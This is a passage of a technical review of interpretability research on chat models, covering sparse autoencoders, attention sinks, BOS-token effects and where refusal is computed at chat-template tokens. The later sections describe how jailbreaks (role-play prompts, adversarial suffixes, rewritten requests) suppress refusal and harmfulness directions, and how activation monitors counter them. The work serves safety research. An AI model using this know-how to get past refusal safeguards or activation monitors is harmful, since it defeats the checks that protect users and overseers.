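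*Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models* also tests how interpretable the latents are, though not for special tokens specifically. GPT-4o scored 128 randomly chosen latents from each dictionary on a scale of 1 to 5, based on how consistent the pattern was across the five texts that most activated each latent. For Llama 3.2 3B, 27 of FAST's latents (21.1%) scored 4 or 5, compared with 9 (7.0%) for web blocks and 13 (10.2%) for chat blocks. The difference between 9 and 13 could easily be chance, so for this model the test gives little evidence that chat text alone made the latents clearer. The difference between 13 and 27 is harder to attribute to chance, and it again favours whole conversations.

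In a final experiment, the researchers steered the models with latents that are strongly active at special tokens. They chose the latent most active on the marker that opens a turn for Qwen2.5 7B, and on the marker that opens a role header for Llama 3.1 8B. They added multiples of each latent's direction to the residual stream and examined the models' answers to three questions. They reported that moderate amounts made Qwen's answers more detailed and better organised, while Llama's improved only slightly. Larger amounts made both models repeat themselves, and Qwen sometimes switched languages.

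This is weak evidence that special tokens control the quality of a reply. The paper calls the experiments preliminary and describes sample answers without scoring them. It mentions no comparison with randomly chosen latents and doesn't say that the steering was limited to special tokens. The Qwen latent is also unusual. Its average peak strength was about 40 on the turn marker and 37 on the word "user", but below 4 on "assistant", and the next strongest latent on the turn marker reached only 5. A latent that reconstructs part of a massive activation could show this pattern. Steering with it might then change attention throughout the model without being evidence about roles or instructions.

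### Why these comparisons don't isolate exclusion

Measuring the effect of excluding positions requires two dictionaries whose training differs only in that exclusion. None of the comparisons above meets this condition. Going from web blocks to chat blocks both changes the subject matter and adds the template. Going from chat blocks to FAST changes both which texts share a context and which tokens occupy position 0. The refusal experiment kept the template in both dictionaries, and OpenAI's experiment used only one dictionary.

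Running the model on plain text, without the template, removes more information than dropping the template's positions from the buffer. When a developer drops only the vectors at those positions, later positions can still carry information from the template's markers, as they can from the BOS token.

A suitable experiment would train four dictionaries, one for each combination of two kinds of text and two treatments of the template positions. The model would process all the text inside the same chat template, with web documents as the user's messages. Two dictionaries would train on every position except the first, and the other two would also leave out the template tokens. Excluding the first token throughout would keep its huge norm from distorting the results. Each dictionary should train on the same total number of vectors.

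Existing studies fill the four cells unevenly:

| Text | Template positions kept | Template positions dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | The Pile dictionary in the refusal experiment; Gemma Scope's dictionaries for the Gemma 2 chat model, which keep only the closing template | Only approximations that never included a template, such as the web-block dictionaries of Li and colleagues and the SAE of Wang and colleagues |
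| Chat text | The LMSYS dictionary in the refusal experiment; FAST; very probably the chat-block dictionaries | None |

The empty cell matters most. The closest substitute is the crosscoder mentioned in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that was trained on conversations without Gemma's official template, but in that case the model's input lacked the usual markers.

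Let E be the error in the reconstructed refusal direction at the last template token. The two costs to compare are

cost of web text = E(web, kept) − E(chat, kept)

cost of exclusion = E(chat, dropped) − E(chat, kept)

The refusal experiment indicates that training on web text does a lot of harm, and the third view holds only if excluding positions does much less. That may well be true if the directions the model uses at template tokens also appear at ordinary words, as the crosscoder's latent for harmful requests suggests. If they appear mainly at the template tokens, as the refusal latent in the LMSYS dictionary suggests, exclusion could do as much harm as web text, or more. E(web, dropped) − E(web, kept) is also worth computing, because if exclusion does little harm with web text but a lot with chat text, studies of web-text dictionaries would underestimate what exclusion hides.

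The missing experiment would take little compute. Li and colleagues trained each of their dictionaries for Qwen2.5 7B in 14 to 17 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, so training all four would take less than three days. Dictionaries for a model the size of the one in the refusal experiment would take far less time.

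## Whether attention sinks carry information

The statement that attention sinks carry information can mean three different things:

- The vector at the sink varies with the text.
- The amount of attention the sink receives varies with the text.
- Other positions need the sink in order to work properly.

The last two can be true of a sink whose own vector never changes. The distinction matters for exclusion because a dictionary describes vectors, so leaving a sink out of the training data hides information about the prompt only if the sink's vector varies with the prompt.

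### Sinks inside text and the BOS direction

Under causal attention, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same in every prompt that begins with that token. A sink in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it, so its vector may vary. Su and colleagues call attention sinks uninformative, partly because they tend to fall on delimiters and on words with little meaning. But the vector at such a token may carry more information than the token itself. The vector at a full stop, for example, could summarise the sentence before it.

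Some of these sinks closely resemble the BOS token. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues, 2025) studied versions of Llama 3.2 3B fine-tuned to transcribe speech from sound and video. Some words of the prompt became sinks, as did some of the special markers that show the model where the audio and the video begin and end. In one example, the sinks were at positions 0, 20 and 21. From layer 2 onwards, the vectors at positions 20 and 21 pointed in nearly the same direction as the BOS vector and had massive activations in the same coordinates.

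To test whether this direction causes the sink, Anand and colleagues gave the vector at one position the direction of another and kept its length:

xᵢ ← ‖xᵢ‖ × xⱼ / ‖xⱼ‖

Turning the vectors at positions 20 and 21 to the direction of the nearest ordinary token removed both sinks and their massive activations. Giving the ordinary token at position 10 the BOS direction made that token a sink.

The test shows that a vector's direction can create or remove a sink, but it doesn't show that the vectors at these sinks are empty. Massive activations can hide large differences. Suppose two sinks share massive coordinates with a combined length of 2,500, while the rest of each vector has length 12.8 and is unrelated to the rest of the other. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, is

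2,500² / (2,500² + 12.8²) ≈ 0.99997

The two vectors would look identical by this measure even if they differed in every coordinate except the massive ones. Removing those massive coordinates before comparing the vectors would be a better check. Any content in the remaining coordinates would still be hard for later attention heads to read, because normalisation shrinks it so much.

Other sinks do not resemble the BOS token. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) searched Llama 2 13B for tokens that receive steady attention from later tokens. About 3% of token-layer pairs qualified. Their cosine similarity with the BOS vector was close to zero, like that of ordinary tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found massive activations in this model only at the first token, which would explain the difference. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary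 Attention Sinks* describes a similar group in 11 model families. These sinks arise mainly in the middle layers, last for a variable number of layers and draw less attention than the BOS token.

If any sinks hold content that later positions can easily read, they are probably the kind Cancedda found, where no massive activation dominates the vector. A filter that removes control tokens or large-norm vectors would usually leave these sinks in.

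### Sinks that tag groups of tokens

A sink can also pass on information without holding any content itself. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose a mechanism they call "catch, tag, and release":

1. In some attention head, a group of tokens attends heavily to one sink.
2. The head copies the sink's value vector to each of these tokens, so they all receive the same addition, or tag.
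3. The tag stays in the residual stream, where heads in later layers can use it to pick out the group.

They illustrate it with a two-layer model that has to average the numbers after a separator. Each token has two coordinates, one for its number and one for its tag. The table shows the calculation for the sequence 5, 9, separator, 2, 4, with a tag of strength 100.

| Token | Number | Tag at the start | Added by the first layer | Tag afterwards |
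|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Separator | 0 | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 100 | 99 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | 100 | 99 |

The numbers 5 and 9 come before the separator, so they can't attend to it and never receive its tag. The second layer attends only to tokens with a large tag. It gives 2 and 4 half the weight each and outputs 3, the correct average.

The separator starts with the same vector in every sequence, so that vector contains no information about the numbers. The useful information is which tokens attended to it. A dictionary trained without the separator's position could still learn the tag from the tokens that received it, but a researcher using that dictionary would have trouble finding where the tag came from.

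Zhang and colleagues' theorem shows only that one particular choice of weights solves the task using this mechanism. This is weaker than their claim that simple tasks like this one require the mechanism.

They also looked for the mechanism in Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. One head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs fell into groups according to which sink each token attended to. The same grouping appeared in layer 17, which suggests that the tags persist but isn't evidence that later layers use them. To test whether the tags are used, Zhang and colleagues compressed the model by half with three methods. Two of the compressed models lost some of their sinks. With no worked examples in the prompt, all three scored about the same on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. As the number of examples rose to five, the model that kept its sinks began to outscore the other two. This would be consistent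 with sinks helping to separate one example from the next, but the compression methods also differ in many other ways.

*Attention Sinks*, the NeurIPS 2025 version of this work, reports probing experiments in which the tags carry information such as whether a statement is true. This could happen in at least two ways. The sinks' vectors could differ between true and false statements, or the vectors could stay the same while different tokens attend to the sinks. Only in the first case would the sinks themselves hold the information.

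### Making the first token hold a summary

A recent method does put content into the first token, but it has to break causal attention to do so. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, worked with language models and with vision-language models, which also take images as input. While the model reads the prompt, they let the first position attend to the whole prompt at one chosen layer. With v for a head's value vectors and A for its attention weights, the head's output at position 0 changes from

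v₀

to

A₀₀v₀ + A₀₁v₁ + … + A₀ₙvₙ

where n is the last position of the prompt. Every other position keeps its usual restriction, and the weights stay the same. The first token's vector now contains a mixture of the prompt, and later positions can read it for the rest of the reply.

Zhu and colleagues tested how specific this mixture is by trying to match each first-token vector to the correct prompt out of 500. At the best layer, they succeeded about 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Without the change, the first token's vector was nearly the same for every input, as the theory predicts.

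The models could use the summary without further training. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 60.9% on four text benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the best competing method. The layer was chosen separately for each model and benchmark using a tenth of the data, so the gain may be smaller if one layer is fixed in advance.

This result shows only that later positions can read information from the first token if someone puts it there. It doesn't count against excluding the BOS token in an ordinary model, but researchers studying a model that runs with this modification should include the first token.

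### Attention heads that rest on the sink

The amount of attention a sink receives can be informative even when the sink's vector is constant. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) calls a head dormant when it puts nearly all its weight on the sink and so adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The head becomes active when certain inputs draw its attention to other tokens.

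Guo and colleagues first studied attention sinks in a one-layer model trained on artificial text. Usually the next character depended only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the model had to repeat the character before the trigger. The trained head attended to the BOS token at ordinary characters and to the preceding character at triggers. When they removed the head's output, the model failed at the repetitions but predicted ordinary characters as well as before. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, the model did better than chance at the repetitions but was near chance on everything else.

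In Llama 2 7B, they found a comparable head that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text. Ran-Milo cites the same head as a model for the toy task that provably requires a sink.

To see how the sink controls such a head, suppose the head can attend to two tokens, the BOS token with value 0 and a word with value 10. The word's score is always 0. Without a trigger, the current token's query gives the BOS key a score of 4. A trigger changes the query so that this score falls to −4.

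| | Score of BOS | Score of word | Weight on BOS | Weight on word | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 4 | 0 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.18 |
| Trigger | −4 | 0 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 9.82 |

The output rises more than fiftyfold, although the word's score and both values stay the same. The head's output changes only because weight leaves the sink. With more words, if w is the weight on the sink and the sink's value is zero, the output is

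(1 − w) × (weighted average of the words' values)

where the average uses the head's relative weights among the words. The sink therefore sets how strongly the head writes, and the other scores determine what it writes.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) uses the attention weight on the first token to estimate how active each head is. It also notes that the estimate can fail when punctuation or a sink built into the architecture absorbs some of the unused attention. DeepSeek-V4 has a learned sink parameter, but its first token can still receive substantial attention. An estimate based on only one of these two sinks would make a dormant head look active, so the weights on all the sinks need to be added together.

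The formula also assumes that the sink's value is close to zero, which is not true of some sinks inside text. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* trains a classifier to detect false statements from the attention that sinks receive. The classifier relies mostly on sinks with large value vectors, even though its only inputs are attention weights. Heads that attend to those sinks are probably writing something to the residual stream, so their attention is informative for a different reason than a dormant head's.

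### What a circuit diagram loses without the sink

In the two-token example, the BOS token contributes its weight times its value, which is zero with or without the trigger. A diagram that draws connections by contribution would therefore omit the BOS token in both cases. It would show a strong connection from the word when the trigger is present, and a weak one or none when the trigger is absent. The diagram would not show why the connection changed, because the trigger affected only how well the query matched the BOS key.

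Rescaling the attention map makes this worse. Researchers sometimes leave the first token out of attention maps to make the rest easier to see, as Cancedda does in one figure. If they also rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one, the word in the example would receive 100% with or without the trigger, and the head would appear equally active in both cases.

Attribution graphs have a related problem because they hold the attention pattern fixed. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) also trace which latents influence the attention scores. For the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', they picked the query-key pairs that carried most of the connection from "large" to the answer "small", then computed which latents affected each query and key. This could reveal a trigger if they included the pair whose key is at the BOS token,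 but they chose pairs by how much they transmit, and that pair transmits almost nothing.

Researchers can add the missing information without a dictionary for the BOS vector. In each head, the BOS token's score is the dot product of the current token's query with a key that is the same in every prompt, apart from a rotation that many models apply according to distance. Researchers can save this key once, then calculate which latents at later positions raise the score, switching the head off, or lower it, switching the head on. They can do this even if they exclude the BOS token from dictionary training, as long as they keep it in the attention pattern.

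### Easy to reconstruct, costly to replace

Early work on large dictionaries already showed that the first token matters to the rest of the computation. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that the first position in GPT-2 small had by far the lowest normalised reconstruction error (roughly, the error relative to the vector's size). Yet replacing the vector there with its reconstruction hurt the model's predictions more than at other positions. This happened in the layers where the first vector was more than ten times as long as the others.

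The reconstruction is easy because the vector hardly varies. Gao and colleagues looked at the most frequently active latents in several GPT-2 dictionaries. The third most frequent was always one for the first position, where its strength usually fell between 14.6 and 14.8. It was also weakly active at many other positions, with no pattern they could interpret. (They had scaled every vector to the same length before training, which is another way to stop the first token from dominating without excluding it.)

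There are two likely reasons why a small relative error does so much damage, one for each place the extra loss could appear. Gao and colleagues' short description doesn't make clear where they measured it.

Reconstruction error at the first position can distort the prediction made there. Suppose the vector has length 30, but only a part of length 1 matters for the next token. If the reconstruction misses 1% of the squared length, the error has length 3, because 3² is 1% of 30². Late layers subtract the large constant part, which was useful only for attention, leaving an error three times as long as the part that matters. At an ordinary position with a vector of length 1, missing 10% of the squared length leaves an error of only 0.32. The first position therefore ends up with a far worse vector, even though its normalised error is a tenth as large.

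The other concerns later positions, which read the first token through attention. Suppose a head gives the BOS token a score of 4 and each of 20 words a score of 0. The BOS token receives 73% of the weight and the words share 27%. If a reconstruction error lowers the BOS score to 2, the words share 73% instead, and the head writes almost three times as strongly as it should. The same error can affect many heads at every later position, whereas an error at an ordinary word affects only the heads that attend to that word. Gao and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which the large component at the first position mainly serves attention at later tokens.

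Cancedda provides cleaner evidence that a constant vector can be essential. Cancedda studied "dark" directions, the 5% of directions in the residual stream with the least direct effect on the choice of the next token. Removing them from the BOS token alone sharply raised the prediction loss of Llama 2 13B. Cancedda then exchanged the dark components between unrelated texts, position by position. This changed the vector at every position except the first, where the BOS token has the same dark component in every text. The exchange did not cause the large rise in loss that removal had caused. The model's predictions therefore depended on the dark component of the BOS vector, even though that component contained no information about the text.

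### Pruned heads and sparse attention

Some experiments seem to show that sinks matter little. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, scored each head by the average attention it gives the BOS token and removed the heads with the highest scores. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks and perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicts the text as well, on average, as if it were guessing among 10 equally likely tokens at each step, so lower is better.

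| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before and after | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.5% | 64.8%, 64.1% | 10.2, 11.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.5% | 64.9%, 64.3% | 17.3, 19.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 71.6%, 69.4% | 10.2, 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 67.3%, 63.1% | 7.7, 20.6 |

Removing an eighth of the heads reduced accuracy very little, as one would expect if the BOS token allows heads to switch off. A dormant head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so removing it has little effect. Removing the BOS token is a very different intervention, because the dormant heads would have to attend to words and would start adding to the residual stream. Sok and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that the token may remain important even when many of the heads that attend to it are expendable.

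The result for Llama also suggests that some of these heads contribute to the model's predictions. Pruning them nearly tripled perplexity, while another pruning method at the same ratio raised it only to 10.8 but lost more accuracy. Perplexity may have risen so much because Sok and colleagues chose the heads by their behaviour on MMLU questions. A head that is dormant on multiple-choice questions may be active on other text, just as the code head in Llama 2 7B is dormant on Wikipedia but active on code. Scoring heads on several kinds of text would show how many are dormant on all of them.

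Draye and colleagues nearly eliminated the sink. They continued training GPT-2 and OLMo 7B with an on-off gate on every connection between two tokens, and penalised the number of open gates as long as prediction quality stayed close to the original. Only 0.22% of the connections in GPT-2 remained active, far fewer than one per token, yet its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. Attention to the BOS token stayed high throughout the later layers of the original GPT-2, but in the sparse version it fell sharply after the first three layers and was close to zero from layer 5 onwards.

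The gates act after the softmax, so the remaining weights no longer have to add up to one. A head can therefore switch off without a sink by closing all its gates. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found much weaker sinks in their gated models, which is consistent with this explanation.

Even in the sparse model, though, the BOS token may affect a head's output more than its attention suggests. Closing the gate to a token doesn't remove its score from the softmax denominator. In the two-token example without a trigger, closing the gate to the BOS token leaves the word's weight at 1.8%. The BOS token would still be reducing the head's output, but an attention map drawn after the gates would show no connection to it. Draye and colleagues don't specify whether they measured attention to the BOS token before or after the gates.

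Sparse attention doesn't always weaken the sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns to select a few blocks of earlier tokens and applies an ordinary softmax within them. Nearly every token selects the same early block. The softmax weights still have to add up to one, so unused attention presumably still has to go to some token.

The evidence is mixed on whether other positions need the sinks that form inside text. When fine-tuning a model for speech recognition, Anand and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged other tokens from aligning with the BOS vector, and the intermediate sinks disappeared. The penalty reduced the share of words the model got wrong from 12.9% to 11.5% on heavily compressed audio, and from 45.2% to 34.1% on heavily compressed video alone. With little compression, it made almost no difference. In Phi-3, by contrast,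 losing sinks was associated with worse learning from examples. The tasks may explain the difference, since a prompt with several examples has more parts to keep separate than a single recording does.

### Fine-tuning and the first token's vector

Chat training changes the weights, so a chat model's BOS vector can differ from the base model's by one fixed vector per layer. This difference could affect the chat model's behavior in every conversation, perhaps by changing how easily certain attention heads switch off.

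When Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues swapped dictionaries between the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, the dictionaries failed mainly at BOS tokens and line breaks. This is indirect evidence that the BOS vector changes between the two models. But the vector's norm is so large that a change of even 1% would produce a large error, so we can't infer much from the failure about whether the change affects behaviour.

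Anand and colleagues tracked attention through fine-tuning and found that the BOS sink already existed in the pretrained model, while the sinks at the audio and video markers appeared only during fine-tuning. They suggest that the model used these markers to absorb unneeded attention because the markers were in every training example. Chat template markers are also in every chat training example, so they might become sinks in the same way. A norm filter could then discard the template tokens that follow the user's message, even if the developer never intended to exclude them.

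A direct test would be to run the chat model with the base model's keys and values at the first token and measure the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Any mismatch might disturb the chat model's later layers, because they were trained alongside its own BOS vector, so the test should also include random changes of the same size as a control. If swapping in the base model's keys and values changed the predictions no more than the random changes did, there would be little reason to think that chat training stores anything important at the first token.

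## Whether refusal is decided at the template tokens

A chat model computes the first word of its reply from the vector at the last position of the prompt, which holds a template token. If the reply opens with "Sorry", something in that vector must make "Sorry" likely. Refusal will therefore be detectable at the last template token, wherever in the prompt the model computed it. The earlier template tokens after the user's message are a better test, because a model could refuse without using them.

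### Why the last position has to reflect a refusal

At the top of the network, the model gives every vocabulary item a score. It takes the dot product of a learned vector w for that item with the normalised residual stream x at the last position. In the example about France's capital this is position 15, so the gap between the scores of two possible opening words is

s(Sorry) − s(Sure) = (w(Sorry) − w(Sure)) · x₁₅

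A logit gap of 3 makes "Sorry" about 20 times as likely as "Sure", and a gap of −3 reverses those odds. If a model refuses one prompt and accepts another with these odds, its vectors at the last position must differ by 6 along this direction. A simple linear classifier can detect that difference however the model arrived at it. This would also be true without a chat template, but the last position would then hold the question mark.

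The argument holds strictly only for the final layer. A refusal signal halfway up the network at position 15 is a real finding, since it could have appeared in a later layer instead. The argument also covers only the first word of the reply. Llama models often refuse with "I cannot", but "I" can also begin a helpful reply, so whether the model refuses could remain undecided for one more word.

An attention head at position 15 can read the user's words at positions 5 to 10 directly, so the model doesn't have to use positions 11 to 14. If changing the vectors at positions 11 to 14 changes whether the model refuses, the model is using those tokens to determine refusal, even though it could have done so without them.

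### Where researchers read the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues computed the difference in average activations between harmful and harmless instructions at each layer and each post-instruction template token. These differences were their candidate refusal directions, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best. Because they searched only template tokens, the search can't show that the direction is clearer there than at the user's words. Their main intervention can't show this either, because it removed the direction at every position.

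Later studies don't always use the last position. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares activations with the refusal direction at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B, but at the fifth token from the end in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama's template, that token is the end-of-turn marker (position 11 in the example), and four more template tokens follow it, so the forced-location argument doesn't apply there.

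A direction at the end-of-turn marker could still represent harmfulness rather than refusal. On plain requests, a chat model refuses nearly everything harmful and accepts nearly everything harmless, so a direction that separates refused from accepted requests also separates harmful from harmless ones. Distinguishing the two requires harmful requests that the model accepts or harmless ones that it refuses.

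### Attention and patching in six chat models

Leong and colleagues ran the most direct test of the earlier template tokens. They compared harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length in six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters: two Gemma 2 models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B.

They first measured where attention heads at the last position put their weight. For each head and each region (the user's words or the closing template), they added up the attention weights and averaged over requests. The shift is then

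shift = average weight for harmful requests − average weight for harmless requests

In all six models, large shifts in a head's attention were mostly towards the template and away from the user's words. One head in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B attended to "tea" in a harmless question about green tea, but to "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful.

This shift in attention is at best suggestive evidence that refusal is decided at the template tokens. A head's attention weights add up to one, so a head that attends less to the user's words must attend more to other tokens. The template region also included the last position, so some heads may only have increased that position's attention to itself, which brings in nothing from the rest of the prompt.

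The patching experiment is stronger evidence. Leong and colleagues needed a quick measure of whether the model was going to comply, so they took the average final-layer vector at the last position for harmless requests and subtracted the average for harmful ones to get a direction. A prompt's compliance measure m is the dot product of its vector with this direction. In cross-validation, the direction told harmful from harmless requests with an average accuracy of 98.7%. This shows that the measure works, but it isn't evidence about the template, because the forced-location argument predicts high accuracy in the final layer at the last position.

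They then processed each harmful request and replaced the value vectors in one region with those from the paired harmless request. They left the last position out, since changing it would have affected the measure directly. The effect of a patch is, in essence, the share of the gap it closes:

(m(patched) − m(harmful)) / (m(harmless) − m(harmful))

They patched the heads cumulatively, starting with the most important. Patching the template region in a few heads moved the measure a long way towards compliance. Patching the user's words moved it little, and in most models the difference between the two remained large as they patched more heads. In a separate experiment, intervening only in the template region also made the models comply with many harmful requests.

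These results show that the last position gets its information mostly from the template tokens just before it, but they don't establish that the model recognises harm there. When Leong and colleagues patched the user's words, they left the template's values as the harmful request had produced them. Those values could already contain a summary of the request, which the last position would still receive.

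The two experiments are also not fully independent, because patching a value changes a head's output by the attention weight times the change in the value. If a head puts 60% of its attention weight on the template and 10% on the user's words, the same change in value has six times the effect at the template. Leong and colleagues patched values on harmful requests, where the first experiment had already found more weight on the template.

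To locate the important vectors more precisely, Leong and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on harmless requests and replaced one residual-stream vector at a time with one from the paired harmful request. Replacing the vector at the last position in the final layer recovers the whole refusal signal by construction. But replacing vectors at earlier template positions also recovered a large share of it, mostly in the middle layers. So in these two models, the earlier template tokens hold enough information to push a harmless request towards refusal.

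### Monitoring harm throughout the reply

Leong and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They measured how often the vectors at each template position fell on the harmful side of a line dividing harmful from harmless requests. For failed jailbreaks, this rate started low, rose sharply in the middle layers at the last three template positions, and ended near the rate for ordinary harmful requests. For successful ones, it rose only modestly.

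They suggested that the models rely too much on this one part of the prompt. As a remedy, they took a harmfulness direction from the template region and checked each token of the reply against it as the model wrote. When a token's vector exceeded a threshold along that direction, they strengthened the direction to trigger a refusal. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

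| Model | Attack | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Fixed role-play prompt | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Adversarial suffix | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Rewritten request | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fixed role-play prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Adversarial suffix | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Rewritten request | 56.6% | 16.2% |

These are large reductions, though the test covers only attacks. It leaves open how many harmless requests the monitored models would also refuse.

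A direction computed at template tokens also separated harmful from harmless text at reply tokens, most reliably in the middle layers. So the template tokens aren't the only place where the model represents harm.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt. At each position, the researchers formed one cluster of vectors from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the vectors for harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused.

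| Request | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The vectors at the end of the instruction grouped by harmfulness, while those at the last template token grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model represents harmfulness at the first position and refusal at the second.

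The result for the last template token is partly guaranteed, because that vector has to reflect the opening of the reply. The result for the end of the instruction is more surprising, since the model could have decided whether to refuse by then. The team checked neighbouring positions too, and reports in a forum post, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, that only the last instruction token showed the harmfulness pattern. This makes it less likely that the template tokens copy the harmfulness signal forward unchanged.

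However, the last token of the instruction differs from one request to the next. If most harmful requests in a dataset end in a noun and most harmless ones end in a full stop, the difference between their averages at that position will largely reflect the difference between nouns and full stops. Harmful requests that the model accepted would also end in nouns, so they would fall into the harmful cluster regardless of how the model judged them.

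Zhao and colleagues have causal evidence that is harder to attribute to punctuation. They described a request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. This reverses the usual link between harm and negative replies, since recognising harm now calls for an affirmative answer. Zhao and colleagues then changed the activations along each direction:

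| Request | Unchanged answer | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | "No" |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer in the way a changed judgement of harm would. A direction that only distinguished nouns from full stops would probably not do that. In Llama 2, the two directions were also nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

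The refusal direction led to "No" in both rows. A reader of the forum post objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The team replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words the model learned to use in refusals. A direction computed at the last position could easily work this way, because vectors there determine the next word. It may therefore reflect how a refusal begins more than how the model chose to refuse.

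Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, computed both directions again, with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and separated in the late layers, where they were nearly at right angles by layer 27 of 32, so whether the two concepts look separate depends on the layer. They found the same structure in five model families. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* similarly describes both overlapping and separate information about harm and instructions in Qwen3-1.7B.

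Chua and colleagues then looked at layer 27 during three kinds of successful jailbreak. Prompts that gave the model a persona left the harmfulness direction active but suppressed the refusal direction. Requests disguised as code suppressed both. Rewritten requests suppressed the harmfulness direction but left the refusal direction active at the template, and the model complied anyway. This last result is hard to reconcile with their general claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the reply starts. It also suggests that activity along this direction at the template isn't enough to produce a refusal.

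### Removing parts of the template

If refusal is decided at the template tokens, removing them should weaken it. Zhao's team reports in a forum post that removing them weakened refusal significantly, and that this observation prompted their study. In one of their examples, Llama 2 may stop refusing a prompt when the closing instruction marker is missing.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for three newer models. It is a study of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger one. The students were chat models that already refused harmful requests. Distillation weakened their refusals even though the training data was harmless, and usually weakened them more when the training text used the chat template.

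Budathoki and colleagues removed parts of the template at test time to find out whether particular control tokens explained the damage. The table shows the share of requests in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, that the model complied with. The first figure in each cell is for the original student, and the second is for the same student after distillation with the chat template.

| Prompt format | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B |
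|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat template | 12.2%, 39.8% | 11.6%, 19.6% | 17.7%, 30.8% |
| No BOS or end-of-turn tokens | 16.4%, 25.8% | 15.7%, 23.4% | 32.4%, 38.4% |
| No role tags | 22.3%, 24.8% | 17.8%, 26.0% | 48.8%, 45.8% |
| Request only | 35.7%, 39.8% | 14.5%, 17.0% | 32.1%, 32.8% |

Without the BOS and end-of-turn tokens, distilled students were still less safe than the originals in all three model families. The effect of removing role tags or the whole template varied by model. The researchers conclude that no single component consistently explains the loss of safety.

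The first figures bear more directly on where refusal happens. Original students given only the request still failed to comply with 64% to 86% of harmful requests. Some of these failures may not be refusals, since a model without its template may also ramble or continue the question. But the models don't need the template to avoid most harmful answers.

Removing more of the template doesn't always weaken refusal more, either. In Qwen, removing only the role tags raised compliance to 48.8%, while removing the whole template raised it to 32.1%. If each part of the template contributed separately to refusal, removing the whole template should have raised compliance the most. A partial template may disrupt the model more than a missing one, which makes it hard to infer a token's function from the effect of deleting it.

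Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B appear in both this study and the patching study. In Gemma, patching the template region strongly affected the compliance measure, yet removing the template raised compliance by only three percentage points. The model probably uses the template when it is present but can refuse without it. Patching leaves a misleading signal at positions the model still reads, whereas deletion makes it use information from other positions. Llama seems to depend more on the template, since removing it nearly tripled the compliance rate.

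On HarmBench, the original Llama and Qwen students complied much less often when the request was in the chat template than when it was given alone. After chat-format distillation, this protection almost disappeared, while compliance on the request alone changed little. Distillation may have removed the part of refusal that depended on the template, but the pattern may also be specific to HarmBench. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, the damage was larger without the chat template than with it in all three models.

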